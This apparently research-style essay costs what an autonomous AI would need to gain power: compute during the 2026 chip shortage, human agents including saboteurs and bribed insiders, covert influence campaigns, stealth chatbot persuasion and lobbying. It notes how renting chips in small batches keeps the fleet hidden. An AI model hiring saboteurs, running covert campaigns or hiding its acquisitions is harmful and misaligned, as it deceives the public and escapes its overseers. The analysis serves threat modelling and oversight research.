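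MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less on a year of research compute than the $263 million it costs to rent 10,000 H100s for a year, although Z.ai's figure excludes hardware it owned. Neither company was at the frontier, but Z.ai makes GLM, one of the open models that became popular in 2026. A research programme good enough to produce a competitive open model therefore cost about 0.4% of the reference figure. An AI that already knew how its developers had trained it might need even fewer experiments.

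According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Both figures include the cost of serving customers, so research accounts for only part of them. Even so, an AI that wanted to match everything a leading laboratory does would have to spend roughly the reference figure. It could train one very large model for a small fraction of that amount, or run thousands of agents for less than 1% of it.

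Research also has costs besides compute. Cottier and colleagues found that staff, including their pay in shares, accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four models released between 2020 and 2023. An AI that could do the research itself would avoid much of this expense, but it might not succeed. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, only five companies have been able to spend billions of dollars on developing a cutting-edge model, and three of them have had little success.

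### The chip shortage of 2026

In early 2026, even customers with plenty of money could fail to find chips. SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand rentals, which customers can start and stop at will, had sold out for every type of GPU. By March it was almost impossible to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time. When the firm looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September.

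Demand had jumped because businesses were using many more AI agents, which run for long periods and use a lot of computing power. Supply was slow to respond. Memory chips had become so expensive that server makers raised their prices, and some data-centre operators delayed or cancelled their plans. The big cloud companies were on course to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, but *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) concluded that the industry still wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand.

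Published prices barely reflected the shortage. The composite H100 index stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 an hour from October 2025 to March 2026, even though on-demand chips had sold out by February. SemiAnalysis explains that providers seldom change their on-demand prices, so in a shortage they run out of chips before they raise prices. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose more, from $1.70 an hour in October to $2.35 in March. For part of 2026, then, many people couldn't rent an H100 at the published price of about $3 an hour. Some customers were competing to rent B200s from Amazon at $14 an hour.

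Large clusters were especially hard to get because AI laboratories reserve them years ahead. They typically sign four- or five-year contracts for 50 megawatts or more, enough for at least 24,000 GB300 chips. The laboratory and the provider negotiate these contracts privately, and the laboratory often helps to design the cluster, including its storage and networking. The provider can then borrow against the contract to buy the chips, so its lenders also care who the customer is. Even an ordinary one-year rental usually requires about 25% of the price in advance, which would be $66 million for 10,000 H100s at $3 an hour. The seller would therefore learn a good deal about a stranger who rented a large cluster this way, even before any formal customer checks.

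Anthropic's search for chips shows how few sellers there are. In spring 2026 it agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent a whole data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of another. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have paid well above the usual price. The deal soon became public.

The shortage had begun to ease by late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and SpaceX cut its rents for smaller Blackwell clusters by 20% to 35%. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX then offered to new tenants at around $5 an hour each. Renting all of them for a year would cost $2.2 billion, or 4.4% of the reference figure.

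The largest clusters, however, may not have become easier to rent. In early December, Musk said that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs without high-speed connections, but rising sharply for large, fast ones. The investor Gavin Baker said that companies wanting at least 1,024 GPUs could not find enough even when they offered more than November's prices. Both men have an interest in strong demand. Musk's company rents out chips, and Baker was an early investor in Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026).

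If they are right, the shortage now matters more for training than for running existing models. A customer who wanted to run agents on 10,000 chips could rent 64 at a time in about 157 separate deals, and no single provider would see the whole fleet. Some of the sellers might not be cloud companies. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who said that AI start-ups were quietly looking for tenants for their spare servers. Training is much harder to divide up, because the chips must constantly exchange results over fast connections. Anyone who wants 100,000 chips for a single run still has to approach one of the few companies that own a cluster of that size.

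## What does it cost to hire people to act for an AI?

An AI system with enough chips can plan, write and send messages, but some actions still need a person. A human agent is a person paid to act in the physical or social world for someone else, possibly an AI. At $35 an hour, 1,000 full-time human agents would cost about $70 million a year, or 0.14% of the $50 billion reference figure. Saboteurs in Europe have worked for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars each. Insiders who sell secrets can cost more, but one of the most serious recent American cases involved no more than $4 million. An AI could therefore afford to hire many people, though it might struggle to find competent ones who keep quiet.

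### What an AI needs people for

An AI most obviously needs people for physical tasks, such as collecting a package or installing equipment. It also needs them for legal acts such as signing a lease, which for now it cannot do in its own name. Banks and many websites require proof of identity to open an account, and some buildings and computer systems admit only employees. A person on the spot may also notice a problem that a photograph would not show.

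Advertisements for odd jobs suggest how common some of these needs are. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks advertised on 31 May 2026, almost all on RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people. Of these, 48.5% required action in the physical world, 30.9% asked for proof of the worker's identity, and 24.4% required the worker to use or verify an account on another service.

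Most of the advertisers were people, so these figures may not reflect what AI systems would hire people to do. Of the listings labeled "agent" or "bot", 75% involved physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55% of those labeled "human". But the agent and bot listings came from only 20 names, and YeckehZaare chose the comparison after seeing the data.

### Ordinary paid work

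AI agents can hire people through RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026. Workers list their skills and hourly rates, and common jobs include deliveries, photographs and attending events, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected the 303 listings public on 20 February. The median price was $25 per worker. Excluding two joke offers of about $1 million, prices ranged from $1 to $1,000. At the median price, $1 million would pay for 40,000 tasks.

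Hourly pay is harder to determine, because most listings offer a fixed sum for the job. The Decoder found an early offer of $100 for holding up a sign that said an AI was paying for it. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that in October a Hungarian artist paid someone $70 to hold a similar sign in Budapest for two hours. That is $35 an hour, probably well above the usual rate for unskilled work in Hungary. It is also close to the average of $37 an hour that YeckehZaare paid people to classify the listings, work that takes more skill.

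The number of people who have signed up is a poor guide to how much work they get. By the company's count, 539,000 people had registered within two weeks of the launch. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reported 776,000 in July, and the company's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, gives 787,000. In February the site's 303 listings had room for 12,049 workers, about one place for every 45 people registered. Only 37 of the listings were marked as completed, and the site showed no workers for 35 of those. By 31 May, 404 of YeckehZaare's 779 tasks were marked "cancelled".

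Neither study could show whether anyone got paid. The reporter who wrote Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* reports that one of its two authors did a small task as a test, but the advertiser never accepted the application or paid for the work.

Few of the employers seem to be AIs. RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from humans who run or use agents. Only 72 of YeckehZaare's 779 tasks had an agent or bot label. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of their 303 listings came through the site's channels for software, though a person could have been directing the software. The site labelled all 99 "human", so workers could not tell from the label whether an AI was hiring them.

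RentAHuman lacks paying customers. Its 303 listings in February attracted 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per listing. An AI with money could probably fill small, lawful jobs within days.

### Saboteurs in Europe

Since Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western officials have accused it of paying civilians to commit arson, vandalism and other attacks in European countries that support Ukraine. Moscow denies this. These cases show how much money people accept to do harm for a client they may never meet.

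*More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the Dutch research institute ICCT, which works with the think tank GLOBSEC, counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026. It identifies 172 people who took part, about 95% of whom had no formal link to Russian intelligence. Money was the most important motive.

Most of the sums below come from *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, by the British defence institute RUSI. The paper draws on a workshop with investigators and police. The figure for the London fire is from The Moscow Times (2026).

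| Task | Offered | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti | a few dollars | not known |
| Installing a camera | $400 | not known |
| Reconnaissance in Poland, 2024 | not known | about $600 |
| Sabotage by three people in one case | not known | about $1,000 each |
| Arson at an IKEA store in Vilnius, 2024 | €10,000 | a used vehicle |
| Arson at a London warehouse, 2024 | £9,000 ($12,300) | reportedly less |
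| Serious offences such as murder | up to $10,000 | not known |

Pay also depended on who did the work. People who travelled to another country for an attack usually got a few hundred euros, according to ICCT, while committed supporters of Russia often got several thousand, perhaps because they were willing to attempt more ambitious attacks. One participant in RUSI's workshop said Ukrainians were often offered about a tenth of what recruits in Western Europe received.

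If all 172 people had received $10,000 each, more than most of them did, the total would be $1.7 million over four years, or about 0.003% of the reference figure. The campaign certainly cost more, because this sum leaves out intelligence officers, intermediaries, materials and anyone investigators have not identified. But even 100 times as much would be 0.34% of the reference figure.

The damage was often large compared with the pay. The London warehouse held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. After parcels exploded at DHL sites in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham in 2024, cargo companies and aviation authorities changed their security procedures. When an explosion damaged the Warsaw–Lublin railway in November 2025, Poland deployed thousands of soldiers to protect infrastructure. Participants in RUSI's workshop stressed that even failed attacks can spread fear and use up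 police time.

British investigators concluded that the three young men who set the London fire did not know they were working for Russia, according to *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026). The men would have been no more likely to find out if their client had been an AI.

Nobody knows what share of saboteurs the police catch. An earlier version of the ICCT–GLOBSEC count, which UNITED24 Media describes, had 110 incidents up to July 2025, of which attackers carried out 89 and the authorities foiled 21, or 19%. But European security services say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded, according to Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe*. The count and the services' claim could both be true if the services keep many foiled plots secret.

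An attacker may remain unidentified even after the attack becomes public. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone but rarely identified the perpetrators. ICCT links only 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over all four years. Some of the 320 may have been unrelated to Russia, or may not have been sabotage at all.

### Insiders who sell access or secrets

An insider already has a password, a security clearance or the trust of colleagues, and outsiders can't easily get these by hiring more people. One might expect insiders to be expensive, but known spies have mostly earned little. Official US figures cover 209 Americans who spied or tried to between 1947 and 2015, and only four of them are known to have received $1 million or more. The payments are public for 50 of those who began in 1990 or later:

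| Total payment | Number of spies |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34 |
| $1,000 to $9,999 | 4 |
| $10,000 to $99,999 | 9 |
| $100,000 to $999,999 | 3 |

Over the whole period, the authorities caught about half of the unpaid spies before they could hand anything over, and another quarter spied out of conviction and did not ask for money. The 34 who earned nothing therefore do not show that secrets can be obtained without payment. The risks were high for nearly everyone. Of the 66 people in the post-1990 group whose sentences are known, all but three went to prison.

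Companies' secrets can sell for more. Peter Williams, a general manager at a US defence contractor, stole at least eight components of hacking software over three years and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. He was to receive up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, or 0.008% of the reference figure. The department later announced that a court had sentenced him to 87 months in prison and that, according to prosecutors, the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices.

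Angelo Martino's job was to negotiate with extortionists on behalf of companies they had hacked. In 2026 he pleaded guilty to helping the extortionists by telling them how much his employer's clients could afford to pay. Tom's Hardware's *Ransomware negotiator pleads guilty after leaking victims' insurance details to 'BlackCat' hackers* puts the ransoms at more than $75 million, but Martino's share is not public.

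An insider at an AI laboratory might demand far more than Williams did. The weights of a frontier model can cost over $1 billion to produce, so a copy could be worth a very large bribe. But even a $100 million bribe would be only 0.2% of the reference figure.

### A budget for 1,000 workers

The wage bill for a year of ordinary work is:

Number of workers × hours × hourly wage

A full-time year is about 2,000 hours, so at $35 an hour each worker earns $70,000 and 1,000 workers earn $70 million. Doubling the rate allows for taxes, travel, equipment and premises. The highest rate in the table would suit engineers or lawyers better than people who run errands.

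| Cost per hour | Cost per worker | 1,000 workers | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 | $70,000 | $70 million | 0.14% |
| $70 | $140,000 | $140 million | 0.28% |
| $150 | $300,000 | $300 million | 0.6% |

At $35 an hour, the reference figure would be enough to employ about 714,000 people for a year. The budget does not cover paid influencers or lobbyists, whose value depends on whom they can persuade.

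Workers also need someone to instruct them and check their work, and an AI could do much of this itself. If each chip supports between 0.7 and 3.4 agents, running one agent per worker day and night would take roughly 300 to 1,400 chips. At $3 per GPU-hour, these would cost $8 million to $38 million a year. The workers and their AI supervisors would then cost at most $108 million, less than half the price of renting 10,000 H100s for a year.

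For lawful work, this budget is fairly realistic. Many companies employ 1,000 people, and staff at a company that pays on time and files its tax returns would have little reason to ask who controls it. The company would appear in payroll and tax records, but that wouldn't distinguish it from other employers.

### Why harmful work is harder to buy

Workers who suspect a crime may go to the police, and the risk that at least one will do so grows quickly with the number of workers. Suppose each worker has a 1% chance of reporting the scheme in a given year, whatever the others do. With 10 workers, there is a 90% chance that nobody reports it. With 1,000, the chance is about 0.004%. Even if each worker's chance of reporting were only 0.1%, there would be just a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 reported it. In practice, workers influence one another, and one arrest can lead to others. About 90%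 of the saboteurs whom ICCT identified acted with at least one other person.

Cheap recruits also make mistakes. Dylan Earl, who organised the London arson, reportedly lost part of his fee because he went ahead before his handlers gave final confirmation. Two men who travelled from Spain to Lithuania in 2024 to burn military equipment failed to set it alight. In OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*, the head of an Estonian defence institute calls mass recruitment "trash fishing" because it rarely succeeds but costs almost nothing.

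Russia may have found amateurs inadequate. Poland's internal security service says Russia is moving from individual recruits to "professional" networks (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In *Russia’s low-level agents*, Schuurman (2026) calls such agents "cheap and plentiful", but found that more than a third of the 145 people studied had worked on several operations. Russia would have had less reason to go back to the same people if new recruits had been just as good.

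Neither side can go to court if the other cheats. The IKEA arsonist got a used vehicle instead of €10,000, and several other saboteurs got nothing. A client who never pays will have trouble keeping good people, but a client who pays in advance may get nothing in return. Insiders are also hard to trust. Martino had already betrayed the companies that relied on him, so the extortionists had little reason to expect him to be loyal to them.

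Payments far too small to affect GDP can still be traced. Analysts traced all the money paid to the three saboteurs, who received about $1,000 each, to a single broker's cryptocurrency wallet. Hiring platforms could also catch some harmful jobs early. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules on RentAHuman's 303 listings, and the rules flagged 52 with one false alarm. The site was not using such rules at the time.

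All these prices come from cases that became public, often because someone got caught. Careless people are easier to catch, so anyone skilled enough to avoid arrest may charge much more. If 100 such people charged $1 million each, the total would be $100 million, only 0.2% of the reference figure. The prices could also be too high, since some cheap attacks may have succeeded without anyone recognising them as sabotage.

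The prices also leave out what Russia provided besides money. It had contacts from before the war, trained intelligence officers and somewhere for its agents to go. The men who blew up the railway line in eastern Poland in November 2025 crossed into Belarus straight afterwards. An AI could pay such men many times as much, but it could not offer them a country to escape to unless a government was helping it.

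## What do covert influence campaigns cost, and what do they achieve?

A covert influence campaign is an organised attempt to sway public opinion or a political outcome while hiding who is behind it. The best-documented campaigns, most of them Russian, cost around $10 million a year, or 0.02% of the $50 billion reference figure. AI can now write their posts for about a penny each. But there is little evidence that these campaigns have changed many minds, partly because getting people's attention is much harder than producing text.

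A campaign is covert if its organisers hide their identity or intentions, which is close to the definition in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). A covert campaign can therefore include accurate articles. State broadcasters that publish under their own names are not covert, however biased they are, and the budgets below exclude them.

### Budgets since 2014

The Internet Research Agency was a St Petersburg company whose staff posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 US presidential election. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) cites press reports that the company had about 600 employees and a budget of $10 million in 2014. By September 2016 it was asking companies controlled by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin for more than 73 million rubles ($1.25 million) a month, according to the U.S. Department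 of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*.

Only part of this money went towards interfering in the American election. It paid for a wider programme, Project Lakhta, which also targeted Russians and people in several other countries. In July 2016, just over 80 of the agency's hundreds of employees worked on the United States.

Prosecutors later obtained the accounts. Project Lakhta spent about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Elena Alekseevna Khusyaynova* (2018), a criminal complaint against its chief accountant. Very little of the budget was for advertising. For the first half of 2018, the accountant proposed spending more than $10 million, including about $60,000 for Facebook advertisements, $6,000 for Instagram, and $18,000 for bloggers and Twitter accounts.

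In 2022, Russian contractors launched Doppelganger, a campaign to weaken support for Ukraine through websites that imitated those of established news media. The Psychological Defence Research Institute's *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025) identifies the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm, as one of the main organisations behind it. The agency produced 40,000 pieces of content in four months, according to Euromaidan Press' *From Putin's office to your timeline*.

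Tenet Media, a company in Tennessee, paid commentators who already had an audience. In charges that remain unproven, American prosecutors allege that two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT secretly financed and directed the company, sending it about $9.7 million between October 2023 and August 2024. CBS News' *U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing influencers millions* reports that about $8.7 million of this went to the production companies of three commentators. Tenet published nearly 2,000 videos, which attracted more than 16 million views on YouTube, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company*. The $9.7 million works out at about $4,900 per video and 61 cents per YouTube view.

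Prigozhin died in 2023, but some of his former associates kept working. *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon and Layan, 2026) describes leaked files from the associates' network, known internally as "the Company", which Russia's foreign intelligence service now supervises. The network employed nearly 100 people, worked in some 30 countries and had a budget of about $7.3 million for the first ten months of 2024. Much of the budget paid for articles in local media. These cost up to $600 each in Benin and up to $2,500 in Argentina, and one about Libya cost $10,000.

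Some larger spending estimates include open programmes as well as covert work. An opinion article, Veridica's *The shadow factory of influence*, cites leaked documents that put Russian influence spending in Moldova at 5 to 8 billion rubles a year, or at least $50 million to $80 million. The total includes support for the Russian language and other public activities, so the covert share is unclear.

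Leaked Russian files describe a plan for a research institute in Israel that would publish dozens of papers and videos a month for journalists to quote. The planned budget for the first six months was about 8.8 million rubles ($125,000), including salaries and an office in Haifa, according to Shomrim's *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos Across Europe*.

| Campaign | Period | Cost | Share of $50 billion |
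|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency | 2014 | about $10 million | 0.02% |
| Project Lakhta | 2016 | $12 million | 0.024% |
| Project Lakhta | 2017 | $12.2 million | 0.024% |
| Tenet Media (alleged) | October 2023 to August 2024 | $9.7 million | 0.019% |
| The Company | January to October 2024 | $7.3 million | 0.015% |
| Planned institute in Israel | six months | $125,000 | 0.0003% |

As with the saboteurs, the table covers only cases that became public. But even a campaign 100 times as expensive as Project Lakhta was in 2016 would cost $1.2 billion, or 2.4% of the reference figure.

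Tenet's bank records could have exposed the scheme. RT's transfers made up nearly 90% of Tenet's deposits. They came through shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius, and were often labeled as payments for electronics, including one of $318,800 supposedly for iPhones. The Company seems to have avoided some of this risk by handling part of its budget in cash.

### What a post costs to write

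Musser compared the cost of paying people to write propaganda with the cost of having a language model draft it. If people do the writing, each post costs:

Hourly wage ÷ posts written per hour

A writer who earns $6 an hour and produces 15 posts an hour costs 40 cents per post. Musser assumed wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, based on job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations. Under these assumptions, the average cost was 44 cents per post.

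If a model writes the drafts and a person checks them, each usable post costs:

(Cost of checking one draft + cost of generating it) ÷ share of drafts that are usable

Suppose a person can check five of a model's drafts in the time it takes to write one post. If one draft in five is usable, the labour cost is the same as writing the posts by hand, so the model saves money only if the usable share is high enough above that to cover its running costs. Musser assumed that checking was between 2 and 10 times as fast as writing, and found that a model saves money on average once about 25% of its drafts are usable. For a campaign of ten million posts, a model with 75% usable drafts would save about $3 million, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

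Running a model has become much cheaper since then. Musser's highest price from a commercial provider was $60 per million tokens, whereas SemiAnalysis was paying about $5 on average in spring 2026, and prices have fallen further since. But this barely affects the 25% threshold, because on Musser's ranges the time spent checking drafts accounts for about 20 percentage points of it and the cost of tokens for only about 4. Even if the model were free, about a fifth of its drafts would have to be usable.

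Wages may have risen. In Explainer's *The Return of the “Doppelganger”*, a writer for Doppelganger says that writers earned 100,000 to 120,000 rubles a month. At about 70 rubles to the dollar, the exchange rate in the plan for the Israeli institute, that is $9 to $11 an hour for a 160-hour month, or more if the job was part-time.

The table below assumes that a worker earns $10 an hour, writes 15 posts an hour, and can check drafts six times as fast as writing them, and that 75% of a model's drafts are usable. A post is about 40 tokens long, but the table uses 1,000 tokens per draft because a model may also read the discussion it is joining and reason about its reply. At $5 per million tokens, each draft costs half a cent. In the last row, a model also checks each draft, for another half a cent.

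| Who writes and checks | Cost per usable post | Ten million posts |
|---|---|---|
| People write | 67 cents | $6.7 million |
| AI writes, people check | 15 cents | $1.5 million |
| AI writes and checks | 1.3 cents | $130,000 |

When people check the drafts, tokens make up only about 4% of the cost, so replacing the human checkers would save far more than any further fall in token prices. In 2023, Musser thought most campaigns would still need people to check what the model wrote. An AI running its own campaign could check its own drafts, if it could judge what would pass as genuine.

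The companies that run language models can ban propagandists. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Musser worked, calculated in a summary of the cost model that bans could wipe out the whole $3 million saving. But the company would need a 10% chance of detecting misuse with each post, and each ban would have to cause the propagandist about an hour of extra work. Bans matter much less if a propagandist can switch to an open model that is almost as good.

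Training a new model just for propaganda makes little financial sense. Musser estimated that it would be more economical than cheaply adapting an open model only in campaigns of more than about 410 million posts. Hanhijärvi (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* that Russian groups mostly use AI tools that anyone can buy, while Chinese groups can also use their country's leading models.

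These savings apply only to writing. Musser's estimates leave out the cost of running a large network of fake accounts, which is often higher than the cost of writing the content. At Tenet, about 90% of the alleged Russian money went to three commentators who were valuable because they already had audiences.

### How well AI persuades in an open conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group, who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

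The human persuaders had strong incentives. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, but AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI also moved opinion by 5.9 points more than 19 professional canvassers did.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had been coached against it. Across all the groups, conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

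The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

AI is also far cheaper. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23 in wages. Even a conversation in which an AI used 20,000 tokens would cost only 10 cents at $5 per million tokens.

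Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

These conversations also happened under unusually good conditions. Participants had agreed to take part in a study, and conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. A stranger on social media would struggle to hold most people's attention for that long.

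### How well AI persuades when it hides its purpose

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when an AI has to wait for a suitable moment. They built a chatbot like ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they assigned each person at random to one of three groups for the next eight weeks:

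- **Stealth:** the chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- **Open:** the chatbot behaved normally for eight weeks, and then the user had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.
- **Control:** the chatbot behaved normally throughout.

The stealth chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. When the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a hypothetical vote, the stealth chatbot moved 1% of voters and the open conversation moved 21%. The 1-point estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

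One problem was that basic income rarely came up. The researchers had chosen it because it relates to everyday topics such as jobs and money, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the stealth group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention.

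The brief mentions also did little to persuade people who saw them. The estimated effect on people who received at least one argument was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as users with few, but they were no more persuaded. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that mentioned basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in an open one.

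In an earlier part of the study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and secretly instructed it to speak positively about social media to some of them. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the eight-week campaign did. A hidden slant can therefore work reasonably well once people are discussing the right topic.

The stealth group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people but would also be easier to catch. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. Training a model to be more persuasive, or feeding it biased sources, might have had a larger effect.

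These results matter most for an AI that already talks to millions of people, because it would not have to pay to reach them. If 10 million voters used such a chatbot and the 1-point estimate were correct, about 100,000 would change their position. The real number could be much lower, since participants were paid to use the chatbot often and few Americans have firm views on basic income. A campaign with a single goal would also gain nothing from users who already agreed with it.

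### How many people real campaigns reach

OpenAI's report of August 2026 describes a group, very likely in Russia, that used ChatGPT to promote the "International Burke Institute". The institute claimed to be based in Israel and published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to experts on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The website credited one article, about migration, to a professor of food science. OpenAI does not link the institute to the $125,000 plan in the leaked files.

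Most of the group's social media posts received few views, and the institute's accounts had few subscribers. The group's Telegram channels did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which rates campaigns by how far they spread. This category covers campaigns that appear on several platforms and show some signs of reaching real audiences.

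Propagandists' own figures are much higher. In its internal reports, the Social Design Agency claimed more than 10 million views for a false story that Armenia's prime minister had bought a villa in Marseille (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026, *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*). A similar story, that Ukraine's president had supposedly bought his mother an apartment in Dubai, had 86 million views according to the same kind of internal count. Contractors have reason to exaggerate, and Peruchon and Layan found that the Company's staff praised their own work, played down failures and sometimes took credit for what others had done.

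Some campaigns attract wide attention. In Namibia, the Company forged a letter suggesting that Britain was secretly funding the opposition in return for oil benefits. The story prompted an official denial and, by the Company's estimate, reached 1.7 million people. But views and denials do not show how many people believed a story or changed their vote.

### Why cheap text has not bought much influence

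Writing posts was already cheap before language models. At Musser's average of 44 cents per post, ten million posts cost $4.4 million, which a government could easily afford. So the cost that AI has removed was probably not stopping anyone with a large budget.

Winning attention is harder, and it is a contest action. A propagandist competes with news, entertainment, friends and the political campaigns that disclose their spending. If every side can produce 50 times as many posts for the same money, people still have no more time to read them. Many also avoid politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026.

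This could change if covert campaigns moved from posts to conversations. The open conversation in the experiment by Velez and colleagues was open only about its aim, and a campaign could be equally open about its aim while lying about who was paying for it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that some covert operations reportedly already use AI to exchange messages with voters. A front organisation could also pay people to talk, as researchers do. Paying a million people $5 each would cost $5 million, or 0.01% of the reference figure, and the AI would add perhaps $100,000. However, most of the effect would probably fade within months, and with a million participants, somebody would be likely to ask who was behind it.

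Campaigns can also try to influence the chatbots that people already use. The Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026* translates a leaked Social Design Agency plan that includes websites resembling Wikipedia for Germany and Armenia. For each site, the agency aimed to edit 100 articles a month and use them to "train" six AI platforms. The plan lists targets but no results, so it is unclear whether any chatbot has repeated the material. If the plan worked, people who asked a chatbot about the subject would get the agency's message from a source they trusted, and the agency would not have to find its own audience.

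Another way to get attention is to do something that newspapers will report. In September 2025, a small team left pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. An internal report in the leaked files claims wide coverage in the world's media as a success. A Serbian court later convicted three men and found that Russian intelligence had directed them. An AI would have to hire people for a stunt like this.

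A company or an AI that controlled a popular chatbot wouldn't need any of these methods. But Velez and colleagues point out that it would still have to put its message into the chatbot's answers, where outsiders could find it by regularly asking the same questions and checking whether the answers had changed.

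## What do lobbying and election spending cost, and what do they achieve?

Lobbying means trying to persuade officials to adopt, change or drop a policy, usually with the help of paid specialists. In the United States it is legal and much of it is public. Clients spent about $5.3 billion on federal lobbying in 2025, about a tenth of the $50 billion reference figure. That is roughly $14.5 million a day, and each day's spending was more than Russia's Project Lakhta spent in all of 2016. An AI system with a few hundred million dollars could outspend any company on lobbying in Washington, but it would be much less sure of getting the laws or election results it wanted.

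### The price of lobbying in Washington

The $5.3 billion total comes from Bloomberg Government's *Annual Top Lobbying Firms Report Reveals $5.3 Billion Industry Spending in 2025*. Lobbying firms received almost $130 million of that year's spending for work related to AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That figure is rough. It includes the whole fee from any report that mentions AI, even if the firm also worked on taxes or trade, and the search terms included "big data" and "self-driving". But it leaves out lobbyists whom companies employ directly.

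Individual AI companies spend much less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The latest separate figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are for the second quarter, from Quartz (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) is the source for Meta's third-quarter figure, the highest of any big technology company. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) gives the 2025 total for four companies.

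| Who spent it | Period | Amount | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clients, on all issues | 2025 | $5.3 billion | 10.6% |
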